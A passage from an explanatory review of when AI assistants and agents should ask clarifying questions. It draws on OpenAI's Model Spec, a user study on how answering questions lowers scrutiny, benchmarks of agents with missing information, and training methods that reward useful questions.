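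The simple version also considers only one question at a time. Suppose five details are missing and knowing each one is worth 0.8. If asking a question imposes a burden of 1, no single detail justifies asking, but one message that asks about all five might impose a burden of 3 and be worth 4. Two facts may also be useful only together, and an agent that looks one step ahead will then ask about neither.

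### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the version of 27 October 2025, a model that can't work out what the user wants should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", and state assumptions and ask questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). It should also assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. OpenAI explains only some of the choices in its examples, so the reasons in the last column are mostly inferences from the calculation above.

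| Request | What the model should do | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write a Valentine's card for my husband | Ask about tone and shared memories | A generic card is worth little |
| Name popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction | One city is much likelier, and a correction is cheap |
| Say who is on the Giants' roster | Ask which team, unless saved context shows which one the user supports | Several teams are plausible |
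| Translate this code and output only code | Translate it without asking | A program may be waiting for the output |

The rule can explain both of the first two rows, although they seem to conflict. If "the Giants" is equally likely to mean the baseball, football or Japanese team, and the values are the same as before, asking yields 9. Guessing one team and stating the assumption also yields 9 if users always notice a wrong guess, and less if they sometimes don't.

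The code example shows how to state an assumption when the format doesn't allow conversation. The approved answer starts with a code comment naming the environment the program is meant to run in. The output is still valid code, and a developer reading it can see the assumption.

OpenAI's advice for agents is more cautious. When the user's goals are unclear, the agent should minimize the "expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the agent to book everything. The agent first lists what it intends to do, including a preference for non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks for approval. This combines a question with stated assumptions, so the user can settle many details with one reply.

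In another example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the model proposes archiving them instead. The model has no more information about which emails the user needs, but a wrong guess would do much less harm because archived emails can be recovered. This can be better than asking a question, especially when the user couldn't name every email worth keeping.

OpenAI also warns that if an agent asks users to approve trivial actions, they may get into the habit of confirming everything. Each unnecessary question would then make the user less likely to catch the next error.

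The October 2025 wording may be out of date. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Model Spec on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. The August update clarified how models should handle false premises, removed outdated guidance for older models and added a section on capabilities and limits. The notes don't mention a change to the advice on asking questions, but they refer to other small changes without describing them.

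The advice isn't evidence of what models do either. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go". Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI models on 596 short conversations that covered the text-only parts of the Spec. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in 87% of them and GPT-4o in 72%, according to a grader model. They give no separate figure for clarifying questions, and the test doesn't cover agents, where a wrong guess can do the most harm.

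A developer can replace general advice with rules for a specific application. The travel prompt at the start told the model to "clarify ambiguous preferences", so the model had to decide which gaps to ask about. A more precise prompt would tell it to ask for the traveller's nationality before giving entry rules, to assume the group is all adults and say so, and never to pay without approval. A validator can also check whether the model followed each of these rules.

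### What questions do to the people who answer them

The calculation assumes that a question places a small, fixed burden on the user and leads to a better answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that asking also has a less obvious drawback, because people who have answered questions check the result less carefully.

The 180 participants each worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. A brief set out three hard requirements for each decision. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half went straight to the assistant's response. Every participant received one correct response and two that each broke a requirement in the brief.

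The smart lock brief required installation within a week. The assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install the lock themselves or have someone else do it. A faulty response would follow the participant's answer but recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the fault by comparing the response with the brief, which stayed on the screen.

| Outcome | Without questions | With questions |
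|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| All responses accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty responses where the participant named the fault | 38% | 30% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

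The effects on reading time and acceptance were moderate, at 0.54 and 0.38 standard deviations. All the differences in the table were statistically significant except the one for naming the fault. Participants who had answered questions also felt that the assistant understood their needs better, but the two groups' general trust in it didn't differ significantly.

With questions, acceptance rose by 15 points for correct responses and 13 points for faulty ones, so the gap between them only grew from 22 to 24 points. Two-thirds of the responses in the experiment were faulty, but if an assistant makes such mistakes in one response out of ten, most of the additional acceptances will be of correct responses, and users will save time on them.

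Among participants who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty response when the fault concerned a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned another part. They also named the fault less often when the assistant had asked about that part (23% compared with 37%). In the group without questions, 39% accepted a faulty response, which is close to the 43%, so the extra risk seems to lie mainly in the parts that the assistant asked about.

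Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make people feel that a topic is settled, or people may read less critically because the response matches a preference they have just expressed. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the responses followed participants' preferences only where the assistant had asked about them. A third group could help, such as people who receive responses tailored to preferences they gave researchers in an earlier survey, without the assistant asking them anything.

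Participants left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of the faulty responses where they later said they had noticed the problem, so accepting a response did not always mean they had missed its fault. None of them had to use the lock or take the trip, and people may check more carefully when their own money is at stake.

Asking still has benefits. In the same study, the share of responses that participants asked to change because of a personal preference fell from 19% to 11%, which suggests that the questions had removed some mismatches. Zheng and colleagues also cite research on information search in which good clarifying questions improved people's performance and poor ones hindered it. In Li, Tamkin and colleagues' experiment, interviewing people often led to better predictions of their judgments than their own written descriptions did.

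Asking a question may make users less likely to notice other faults, and a rough calculation suggests how much this might matter. Suppose one itinerary in five contains another fault, and catching it saves 6.5 points (the 8 points lost if it is missed, minus 1.5 for the correction). In the study, participants said they had noticed the specific fault in 50% of faulty responses without questions and 40% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, asking a question loses a further 0.2 × 0.1 × 6.5 = 0.13 points on average. That is small compared with the 2.4 points the assistant gains by knowing who is travelling, but it would matter more if a missed fault meant a wrong medicine dose.

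Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems should more thoroughly check the parts of a response that they have asked the user about, and show which requirements they have verified. They warn that a label such as "covered" could make users even less careful. They didn't test these remedies, though the first looks easy to adopt. For example, after asking about installation, the assistant can run a validator for the one-week deadline before it recommends a lock.

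### When to ask during a long task

An agent can ask before it starts or after 50 steps, when it may already have built a lot on a wrong guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 steps on a table before discovering that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

To measure the effect of delay, the researchers tested as many as four models on 84 task versions from Pu and colleagues' collection, each with information missing. The agents could not ask for this information. Instead, the researchers inserted it in a message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the model normally needed with complete instructions. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real code.

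| Missing information | Given at the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Data source, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Data source, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
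| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal after 10% of the steps nearly doubled the success rate, while learning it after 70% made no difference. These tasks took only 6 to 20 steps, so the 10% point was the first or second step. The result is good evidence for settling the goal before the work begins, but it doesn't establish that an agent on a 200-step task could wait until step 20 to ask.

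Gulati and colleagues also claim that information supplied after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than if they had never received it, but their figures don't support this as a general rule. The only clear case in the table is on MCP-Atlas, when the data source was supplied 90% of the way through. The fall there, from 33% to 25%, corresponds to about two of the 28 cases. On SWE-Bench Pro, late information still helped a good deal. However, some of those tasks needed only one step, so all five messages arrived at the same time and the "late" figures partly reflect early information.

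The researchers explain the decline with an upper limit on the value of an answer at time t:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

V(0) is the value at the start, and C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing fact. Taken literally, this definition would make the goal worthless after a single step that depended on that fact, which contradicts the paper's own results. The share of the whole task that the agent has already committed seems a better measure. The limit also assumes that an agent can't redo its work. An agent can often rewrite a function, but it can't take back an email sent to the wrong customer.

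Delay wastes effort even when the agent recovers. Gulati and colleagues compared each run with one that had complete instructions, and counted the actions before the message that appeared only in the run with the delay. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average rose from 0.7 such actions when the message came at 10% to 10.4 when it came at 90%. On a third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, the share of such actions rose from 0% to 21.7%. These figures overstate the waste, because some of those actions may have taught the agent something useful.

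Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether and when to ask questions on TheAgentCompany. Two asked fairly late, with GPT-5.2 asking its first question 43% of the way through on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that no model asked within the best period, but that period comes largely from the short MCP-Atlas tasks. On TheAgentCompany, agents with a missing goal succeeded 8% to 12% of the time no matter when the information arrived, so the data can't show when they should have asked. All three models are also older than the current leading ones.

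An agent can also ask too early. If it hasn't opened the project yet, it may ask for information that it could have found in a file. Liu and colleagues' analysis of programming conversations suggests that this could happen often. The experiment couldn't measure the effort of answering such questions, because the agent received the missing information without anyone having to answer one.

It seems sensible for an agent to first gather whatever information it can without changing anything, then ask the user before the first step that depends on the answer. OpenAI's Model Spec recommends that, where feasible, the model ask its questions while it does preliminary work, so that the user doesn't have to wait twice. A travel agent could compare flights to Lisbon while it waits to hear whether children are coming, but it shouldn't pay for two adult tickets until it knows.

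## Testing whether models ask when they should

Ordinary benchmarks can't measure whether an agent asks questions at the right moments, because they give it complete instructions. A test of this needs some tasks that omit necessary information and some that the agent can finish without asking. Without the second kind, an agent that asked about everything would get a perfect score.

### Building a test from tasks that models can solve

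Pu and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, built the 285 task versions in LHAW from three existing benchmarks. They started with tasks that current models could do, so that a later failure would suggest the missing information was the cause. For MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, each of three reference models had to solve the complete task at least once in three attempts. Full success was too rare on TheAgentCompany, so they accepted its tasks if models reached at least half of the intermediate goals on average.

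Gemini 3 Flash then marked the pieces of information in each task that could be removed. It scored each piece as 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether a wrong value would ruin the task) and for guessability (whether the agent could recover it), which gives

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the agent can't know it. The name of an input file might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent could find it by listing the folder. Gemini deleted one or two pieces from each task and smoothed the wording to make the gap less obvious.

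However, a model can be wrong about what is critical. One task gives the agent an attendance file and a list of pay rates and asks it to calculate each employee's total earnings. The shortened version omits the instruction to calculate but still asks for a payroll file with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings", so most people would work out what to do. Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents on every version and classified each one by the results.

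| Class | Result without the missing information | Number of versions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every attempt failed | 121 |
| Divergent | At least one attempt succeeded, but the outcomes varied | 94 |
| Benign | Every attempt succeeded | 70 |

They discarded versions that had become a different but complete task. For example, if "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", the agent has no reason to ask anything.

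These classes depend on the model that makes the attempts. An agent with a 30% chance of success will fail three times in a row about a third of the time, and the version will then be classed as outcome-critical. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 failed all the outcome-critical versions and solved all the others, which suggests that the labels came from its own runs. The other three models solved between 26% and 45% of the same outcome-critical versions without asking questions.

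### What the agents gained by asking

The simulated user in LHAW is a language model that is given the original instructions and details of what is missing. It answers questions about the missing pieces and tells the agent to use its judgment on anything else. The table shows the share of versions that each model solved at least once in three attempts, without and with access to this user.

| Model | MCP-Atlas: runs with a question | MCP-Atlas: versions solved | SWE-Bench Pro: runs with a question | SWE-Bench Pro: versions solved |
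|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% → 78% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% → 72% | 12% | 69% → 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives 77% for Gemini 3 Pro on MCP-Atlas.) With complete instructions, these models solved 87% to 100% of the MCP-Atlas tasks, so asking recovered 43% to 67% of what they lost when instructions were incomplete. On TheAgentCompany, asking added only 4 to 7 points.

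Almost all of the improvement on MCP-Atlas came from outcome-critical versions, where success rose from 8–14% to 52–76%. On benign versions, the models already succeeded at least 90% of the time, so asking could help little. How often models asked also varied as much by task as by model. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of its runs on MCP-Atlas but 11% on SWE-Bench Pro, so a score on one kind of work is a poor predictor of the score on another.

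GPT-5.2's 22-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is probably inflated. If the researchers selected the critical versions because GPT-5.2 had failed them, it would have solved some of them on a second try even without asking a question.

To measure needless questions, Pu and colleagues divided each model's gain by the number of questions it asked. GPT-5.2 had the lowest gain per question on MCP-Atlas, less than half of Sonnet 4.5's, and a judge model flagged 38% of the runs in which it asked questions for asking too much. But the measure also favors models that rarely ask. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question on TheAgentCompany, where it asked in 18% of runs and solved about four more of the 85 versions. It would be more informative to compare how often a model asks on outcome-critical versions and on benign ones, just as selectivity was more informative for implied constraints.

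Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording can hurt performance more than an omission. Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of TheAgentCompany task versions when the information was deleted and 19.2% when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced it. They suggest that a vague phrase encourages models to guess confidently, while an obvious gap may prompt them to ask. In AM-Bench, omissions did more harm, so the effect probably depends on the tasks.

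### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

An agent that doesn't ask for clarification may have failed to detect the ambiguity, or it may have detected it and gone ahead anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to distinguish these cases using 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people labeled which questions have several possible answers. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. The sample had 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones.

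Ten models, most from 2024 or earlier, received each question twice, once to answer it and once to say whether it was ambiguous. Most models correctly labelled roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions. When the task was to answer, over 95% of responses typically contained an answer. Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, but in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions. The models asked clarifying questions even less often when they were given relevant Wikipedia passages.

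The gap between judging and asking is large, but the judgments may not show that models know when a question is ambiguous. Without the passages, several models also labelled more than 60% of the clear questions ambiguous, so their correct labels on ambiguous questions are weak evidence that they recognized the ambiguity. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, labelling about 90% of the clear questions correctly but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones.

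The prompt in the answering condition also made questions unlikely because it asked for an answer. Su and Cardie sorted the responses into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, with no category for a reply that named all three actresses or stated which film it assumed. Such a reply can serve the user better than a question. The study is good evidence that these models rarely ask by default, but weaker evidence that they hide information they have. Su and Cardie suggest, but did not test, that training rewards answers over admissions of doubt.

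### When repeated answers agree

ClarifyGPT, an earlier system for writing code, compares several programs written for the same request and asks the user about any difference in their behaviour, instead of relying on the model's judgment of the request.

A model has nothing to ask about if it settles on one interpretation of an underspecified prompt. Richter and Papadakis call this semantic collapse in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. One task from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote a function that returns the largest number, whole or decimal, but the exercise's tests expect the largest whole number.

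To measure how common this is, the researchers used versions of 378 MBPP tasks that others had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B each write ten programs per task, then ran the programs on the same inputs. Depending on the model and the kind of fault, all ten programs gave identical results on 50.3% to 73.0% of tasks, so comparing the programs' results would not reveal the fault in those tasks.

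Agreement among the programs is harmless if the model has guessed correctly. GPT-4.1 mini's programs all agreed on 50.3% of the ambiguous tasks, but they were wrong in a little under half of those cases (23.0% of all ambiguous tasks). On the contradictory tasks, they all agreed and were wrong 49.7% of the time.

Taking more samples helps reveal a model's other interpretations, but slowly. If a model would choose another interpretation one time in ten, ten samples will miss it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To have a 95% chance of seeing an interpretation that turns up once in a hundred attempts, a developer needs about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that taking that many samples for these 378 short exercises would cost more than $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

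They also simulated the whole procedure with GPT-4.1 mini, which asked about differences between its programs until the programs all agreed. On the ambiguous tasks, its success rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% it reached with the original descriptions. Two wrong programs may differ only on an edge case, so a question about that difference won't address the real mistake. Unanimous wrong answers rose from 23.0% to 48.7% of tasks during these dialogues. Every dialogue ended in agreement, so each remaining failure counted as unanimous, and the rise doesn't mean that the questions did harm.

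The faults in these tasks are artificial, and they had less effect when the description still included example inputs and outputs. On HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, the faults lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's first-attempt success rate by only 5 points.

### Knowing when enough information has arrived

Many requests have more than one gap, so a model also has to judge when to stop asking. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on problems that can be solved only with every missing fact, each of which a program or database supplies on request. When two facts were missing from a logic problem, models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling them the true number helped only slightly.

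The researchers score "final sufficiency", which is whether the facts the model collected leave only one possible answer. A model can answer correctly without meeting this standard. On MediQ, a medical question test they cite, a 30-billion-parameter model chose the right answer 60% to 70% of the time from the incomplete information it started with, so counting only right answers would overstate how well it asks questions. On the logic problems, models answered correctly once they had all the necessary facts, so their weakness there was in collecting them.

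### Gaps that appear only during the work

In LHAW, the gap is in the instructions, but an agent may also discover a gap only after it has opened the database or read the code. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, contains 300 tasks of this kind, half of them software repairs and half database queries. Human annotators put three to five "blockers" in each task. For example, one query counts "quick pit stops" in motor races, but the database contains no cutoff for how short a quick stop must be. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions.

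A task qualified only if the reference models solved it at most 5% of the time when they could not ask questions, and at least one model solved it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers. The researchers also confirmed that the blockers emerge during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task description but not the database, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

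The simulated colleague is deliberately limited. A fixed model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with the list of blockers and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". This allows a score for both missed and needless questions:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

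An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. Asking about the same blocker twice doesn't lower the score, though, because the second question still counts as relevant.

| Model | Queries: solved with all answers | Queries: solved when it had to ask | Queries: Ask-F1 | Software: solved with all answers | Software: solved when it had to ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
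|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |

These are success rates over three attempts. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the best model (38% on queries and 12% on software). The models failed in different ways. On queries, GPT-5.4 asked about only 22.7% of the blockers. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59.2%, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant.

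The fall in success looks larger than the fall in asking because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent that independently resolves each of four blockers 61% of the time will resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. Recall is therefore a better measure of how often a model asks, but even recall was at most 36% on software. The tasks contain only gaps that nobody can guess, so the results don't show how an agent behaves when a sensible guess would do. Newer models are now available and may score higher than those in the table.

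### Requirements that arrive one at a time

The best-known earlier result comes from ordinary conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per message. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user then reveals in separate messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will say three hours, but the correct answer is five.

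Across 15 models, six tasks and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than with complete instructions. The paper also describes the result as a fall from 90% to 65%, a relative loss of 28%, so the two figures must be averaged differently. The models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then stick to it when new facts arrived.

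This experiment measures how well models handle late information more than whether they ask for it. The user released one piece of information per message whatever the model said, so a good question could change the order of the pieces but not make them arrive faster. The researchers also didn't tell the models that the conversation was incomplete, because they wanted to see the models' default behaviour.

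Follow-up work supports the finding. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) reports that when instructions were split across several messages, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only about 60% of the performance they had when the same pieces came in a single message. Because the wording was the same in both cases, rewording can't explain the drop. *Found in Conversation* (2026) concludes that training can largely close the gap, based on test sets of about 100 instructions per task.

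Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) studied this question in long programming sessions with newer models, using *SWE-INTERACT*, a third benchmark from Scale AI. They took 75 tasks with complete instructions and gave those instructions to a simulated user instead of the agent. The user opens with a vague request, looks through the agent's files after each message, and adds or corrects requirements until the agent has received all of them. They modelled the user on the most common type in a collection of real coding sessions, a senior developer who writes short messages and cares about details.

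| Model | Tasks solved with complete instructions | Tasks solved with the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

The success rate roughly halved for the two best models. Sonnet 4.6 lost 2.5 points, or about two tasks. That drop could be due to chance, especially since the researchers ran the complete version only once.

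Failing to ask explains only a small share of the unsuccessful runs. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of failure in 287 of them. About a third of the labels were for technical bugs. Another third were for requirements that the user had stated and the agent forgot, so an agent can ask good questions and still fail. Misunderstandings and assumptions made without asking accounted for 14%. Another 12% were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, which is a fault in the test.

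### Asking first and building afterwards

Someone who hires a freelancer may have time to answer questions at the start of a job but not over the following weeks. *SWE-CLAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in this situation with 100 tasks based on jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. The agent reads an incomplete request, asks a simulated client as many questions as it chooses, and then writes the software without further contact. A separate copy of the agent, given the same conversation, takes a quiz on the requirements, because the quiz questions could reveal a missing requirement to the agent writing the software.

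GPT-6 Astra delivered software that passed every test on 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63%, and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%. GLM-5.3 Flash scored lowest of the nine models, at 39%. With 100 tasks, the differences among the top three are within the margin of error.

The researchers tested two models under three conditions to find out how much the conversation contributed.

| Model | No questions allowed | After questioning the client | Complete requirements |
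|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions made most of these projects possible, and it closed 62% of the gap for Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Unasked questions explain only part of the remaining gap. Across the nine models, agents also gave wrong quiz answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. The paper has no results for GPT-6 Astra with complete requirements, so it's unclear how many of its 33 failures came from poor questions rather than the difficulty of the software.

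The instructions told the agents to clarify important details, and the scoring does not penalize needless questions. The results therefore show how well current models ask when told to, which is different from noticing a gap unprompted. GPT-6 Astra also identified the requirements and helped write the quiz and the tests, so it may have had an advantage, even though two reviewers checked the tasks for consistency.

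### Simulated users are easier to deal with

All of these interactive tests depend on a program that plays the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how closely such programs match real people on τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

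The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time when people played the customer. It did better with most general-purpose models in that role, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers put more details into each message, were more polite, and complained less when the agent made a mistake. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people made the agent look worse than it did with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to poor role-playing rather than greater realism.

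In a small trial, the researchers prompted GPT-5 mini with a description of the observed differences and told it to behave accordingly. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

These results can't be applied directly to LHAW or HiL-Bench, because a customer in τ-bench can volunteer everything at once, while users in those two tests are supposed to answer only what the agent asks. The people in the study were also acting out a written task, and Zhou and colleagues warn that coding may differ. But the simulators in clarification tests always know the answer, reply at once and don't get tired of questions. The rule for deciding whether to ask depends on all of these factors, so an agent tuned on such a test would probably ask too often in practice.

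The simulated user's manner affects the results. When Raghavendra and colleagues replaced their demanding developer with a neutral user who supplied the requirements on request, four of the five agents solved more tasks. Opus 4.8 rose from 22.7% to 29.3%, still far below the 50.7% it reached with complete instructions, so the user's manner explains only part of the loss.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking of agents stays the same. None of the agent benchmarks described here reports such a check.

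### Deleted details and the details people omit

Researchers who build a test tend to delete details that an agent can't guess, because the omission would otherwise have no effect. LHAW's priority score explicitly favors such deletions. Users tend to leave out what they consider obvious or haven't thought of. So an agent that learns to ask for exact file names may still not notice that a manager means something particular by "top customers".

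Deleting a detail that looks important may not remove anything the model needs. For *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), researchers built a set of 504 conversations that reveal a task piece by piece, as Laban and Hayashi did. An audit by eight people found a systematic labeling fault. Some of the "missing" pieces only confirmed what anyone would have assumed, so a model could have answered correctly without them, but these conversations were labeled as ones where it should have waited. The researchers corrected the labels, removed items with other faults, and kept 423 conversations. A fifth of the original conversations supply everything early, so a model can't score well by always waiting until the end.

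Developers can reduce the problem by starting from real omissions. SWE-Clar takes its hidden requirements from recorded conversations between clients and freelancers, though a model selected them. Wen and colleagues checked their research questions and found that a judge could barely tell artificial gaps from real ones. This check is easy to repeat for any application that keeps its users' first and later messages.

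### An invitation to ask changes the result

The amount of asking also depends on what the prompt says about it, and the tests differ widely in this respect.

| Test | What the model is told or given | Treatment of needless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Su and Cardie | An instruction to answer | Not scored |
| Laban and Hayashi | No hint that information is missing | Not scored |
| LHAW | A tool for asking the user | Gain per question |
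| HiL-Bench | A tool for asking a person | Lower Ask-F1 |
| SWE-INTERACT | A tool for getting requirements from the user | Not scored |
| SWE-Clar | An instruction to clarify | Not scored |

So an asking rate of 5% in one study and 97% in another doesn't show that models have learned to ask. Pu and colleagues measured the effect of wording directly by adding different notes about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions. In 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, the model asked 266 questions when the note said that the user was waiting to help and that it should not guess. It asked 124 when the note described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Completed intermediate goals rose by 25.6 points with the first note and 16.7 with the second.

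With fewer than half the questions, the model therefore kept about two-thirds of the benefit, which suggests that it dropped the less useful questions first. The result also means that how often a model asks depends on its prompt. A developer of a travel assistant should run the test with the prompt that the application will use, on pairs of requests that differ in one fact. For example, the assistant should ask for a traveller's nationality if a question about entry rules doesn't include it, but give the rules without asking if the same message mentions a Brazilian passport.

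## Training models to ask useful questions

An instruction to ask questions affects only the applications whose prompts contain it, so researchers have trained models to ask by default. Ordinary training seems to discourage questions. Usually, people compare several replies to the same message, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Suppose a user asks "Who played Annie?" and one reply names an actress while another asks which film the user means. The first reply looks complete, but the benefit of the clarifying question comes in a later reply that the rater never sees.

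Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) offer this explanation, which they call speculation, in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They tested a remedy but did not test how raters treat questions.

### Scoring a question by the answers it leads to

The remedy is to let the conversation run for one more exchange before judging the first reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi used questions for which different people had given different accepted answers, and treated each answer as a separate user who wanted it. A model plays each user and replies to the clarifying question. The assistant then answers, and a program checks whether this user got the right answer. The score of the assistant's first reply is

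score = users who get the answer they wanted / all users

A question about which actress starred in "Annie" could refer to any of three film versions, so each response is scored against three users who each mean a different film. Naming the actress from the 1982 film is correct for one user and scores 1/3. Asking which film the user means scores 1 if the model then answers all three users correctly, but only 1/3 if it knows the cast of just one film. Ties go to the direct answer, so a clarifying question is preferred only when it leads to correct answers for more users.

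The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models' answers scored 4 to 5% higher than those of the same models trained on ordinary single-reply preferences, and their decisions about when to ask were 3% more accurate. The gains are modest, and all the preferences came from simulated users.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to whole conversations. For each possible reply m, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reward is the average result:

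reward(m) = E[R(conversation so far + m + future turns)]

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

The task score compares the final document, program or solution with a reference. The second term penalises long conversations, and λ sets the penalty per token. A judge model scores how engaging the conversation was. On a document-editing task, looking ahead produced better results than rewarding the immediate reply. This supports the explanation about single replies, although the immediate rewards came from programs and a judge model, not human raters.

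The reported 18.5% gain in task performance is relative to the same 8-billion-parameter model with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. In absolute terms, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and the share of correct maths answers rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

### Rewarding a model for covering what is missing

A reward for the whole conversation does not show which question helped. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) addresses this with AskBench, a benchmark and training method that attaches a rubric, or list of missing details, to each request. To build each rubric, a model deletes or blurs parts of an exam question and records what it removed. For example, one original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain. The shortened version contains only "a patient presents with chest pain" and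 a request for a diagnosis based on the ECG. Its rubric lists the patient's age, his medical history, the sudden onset of the pain and the details of the ECG.

A judge model compares each reply with the rubric and assigns a reward.

| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
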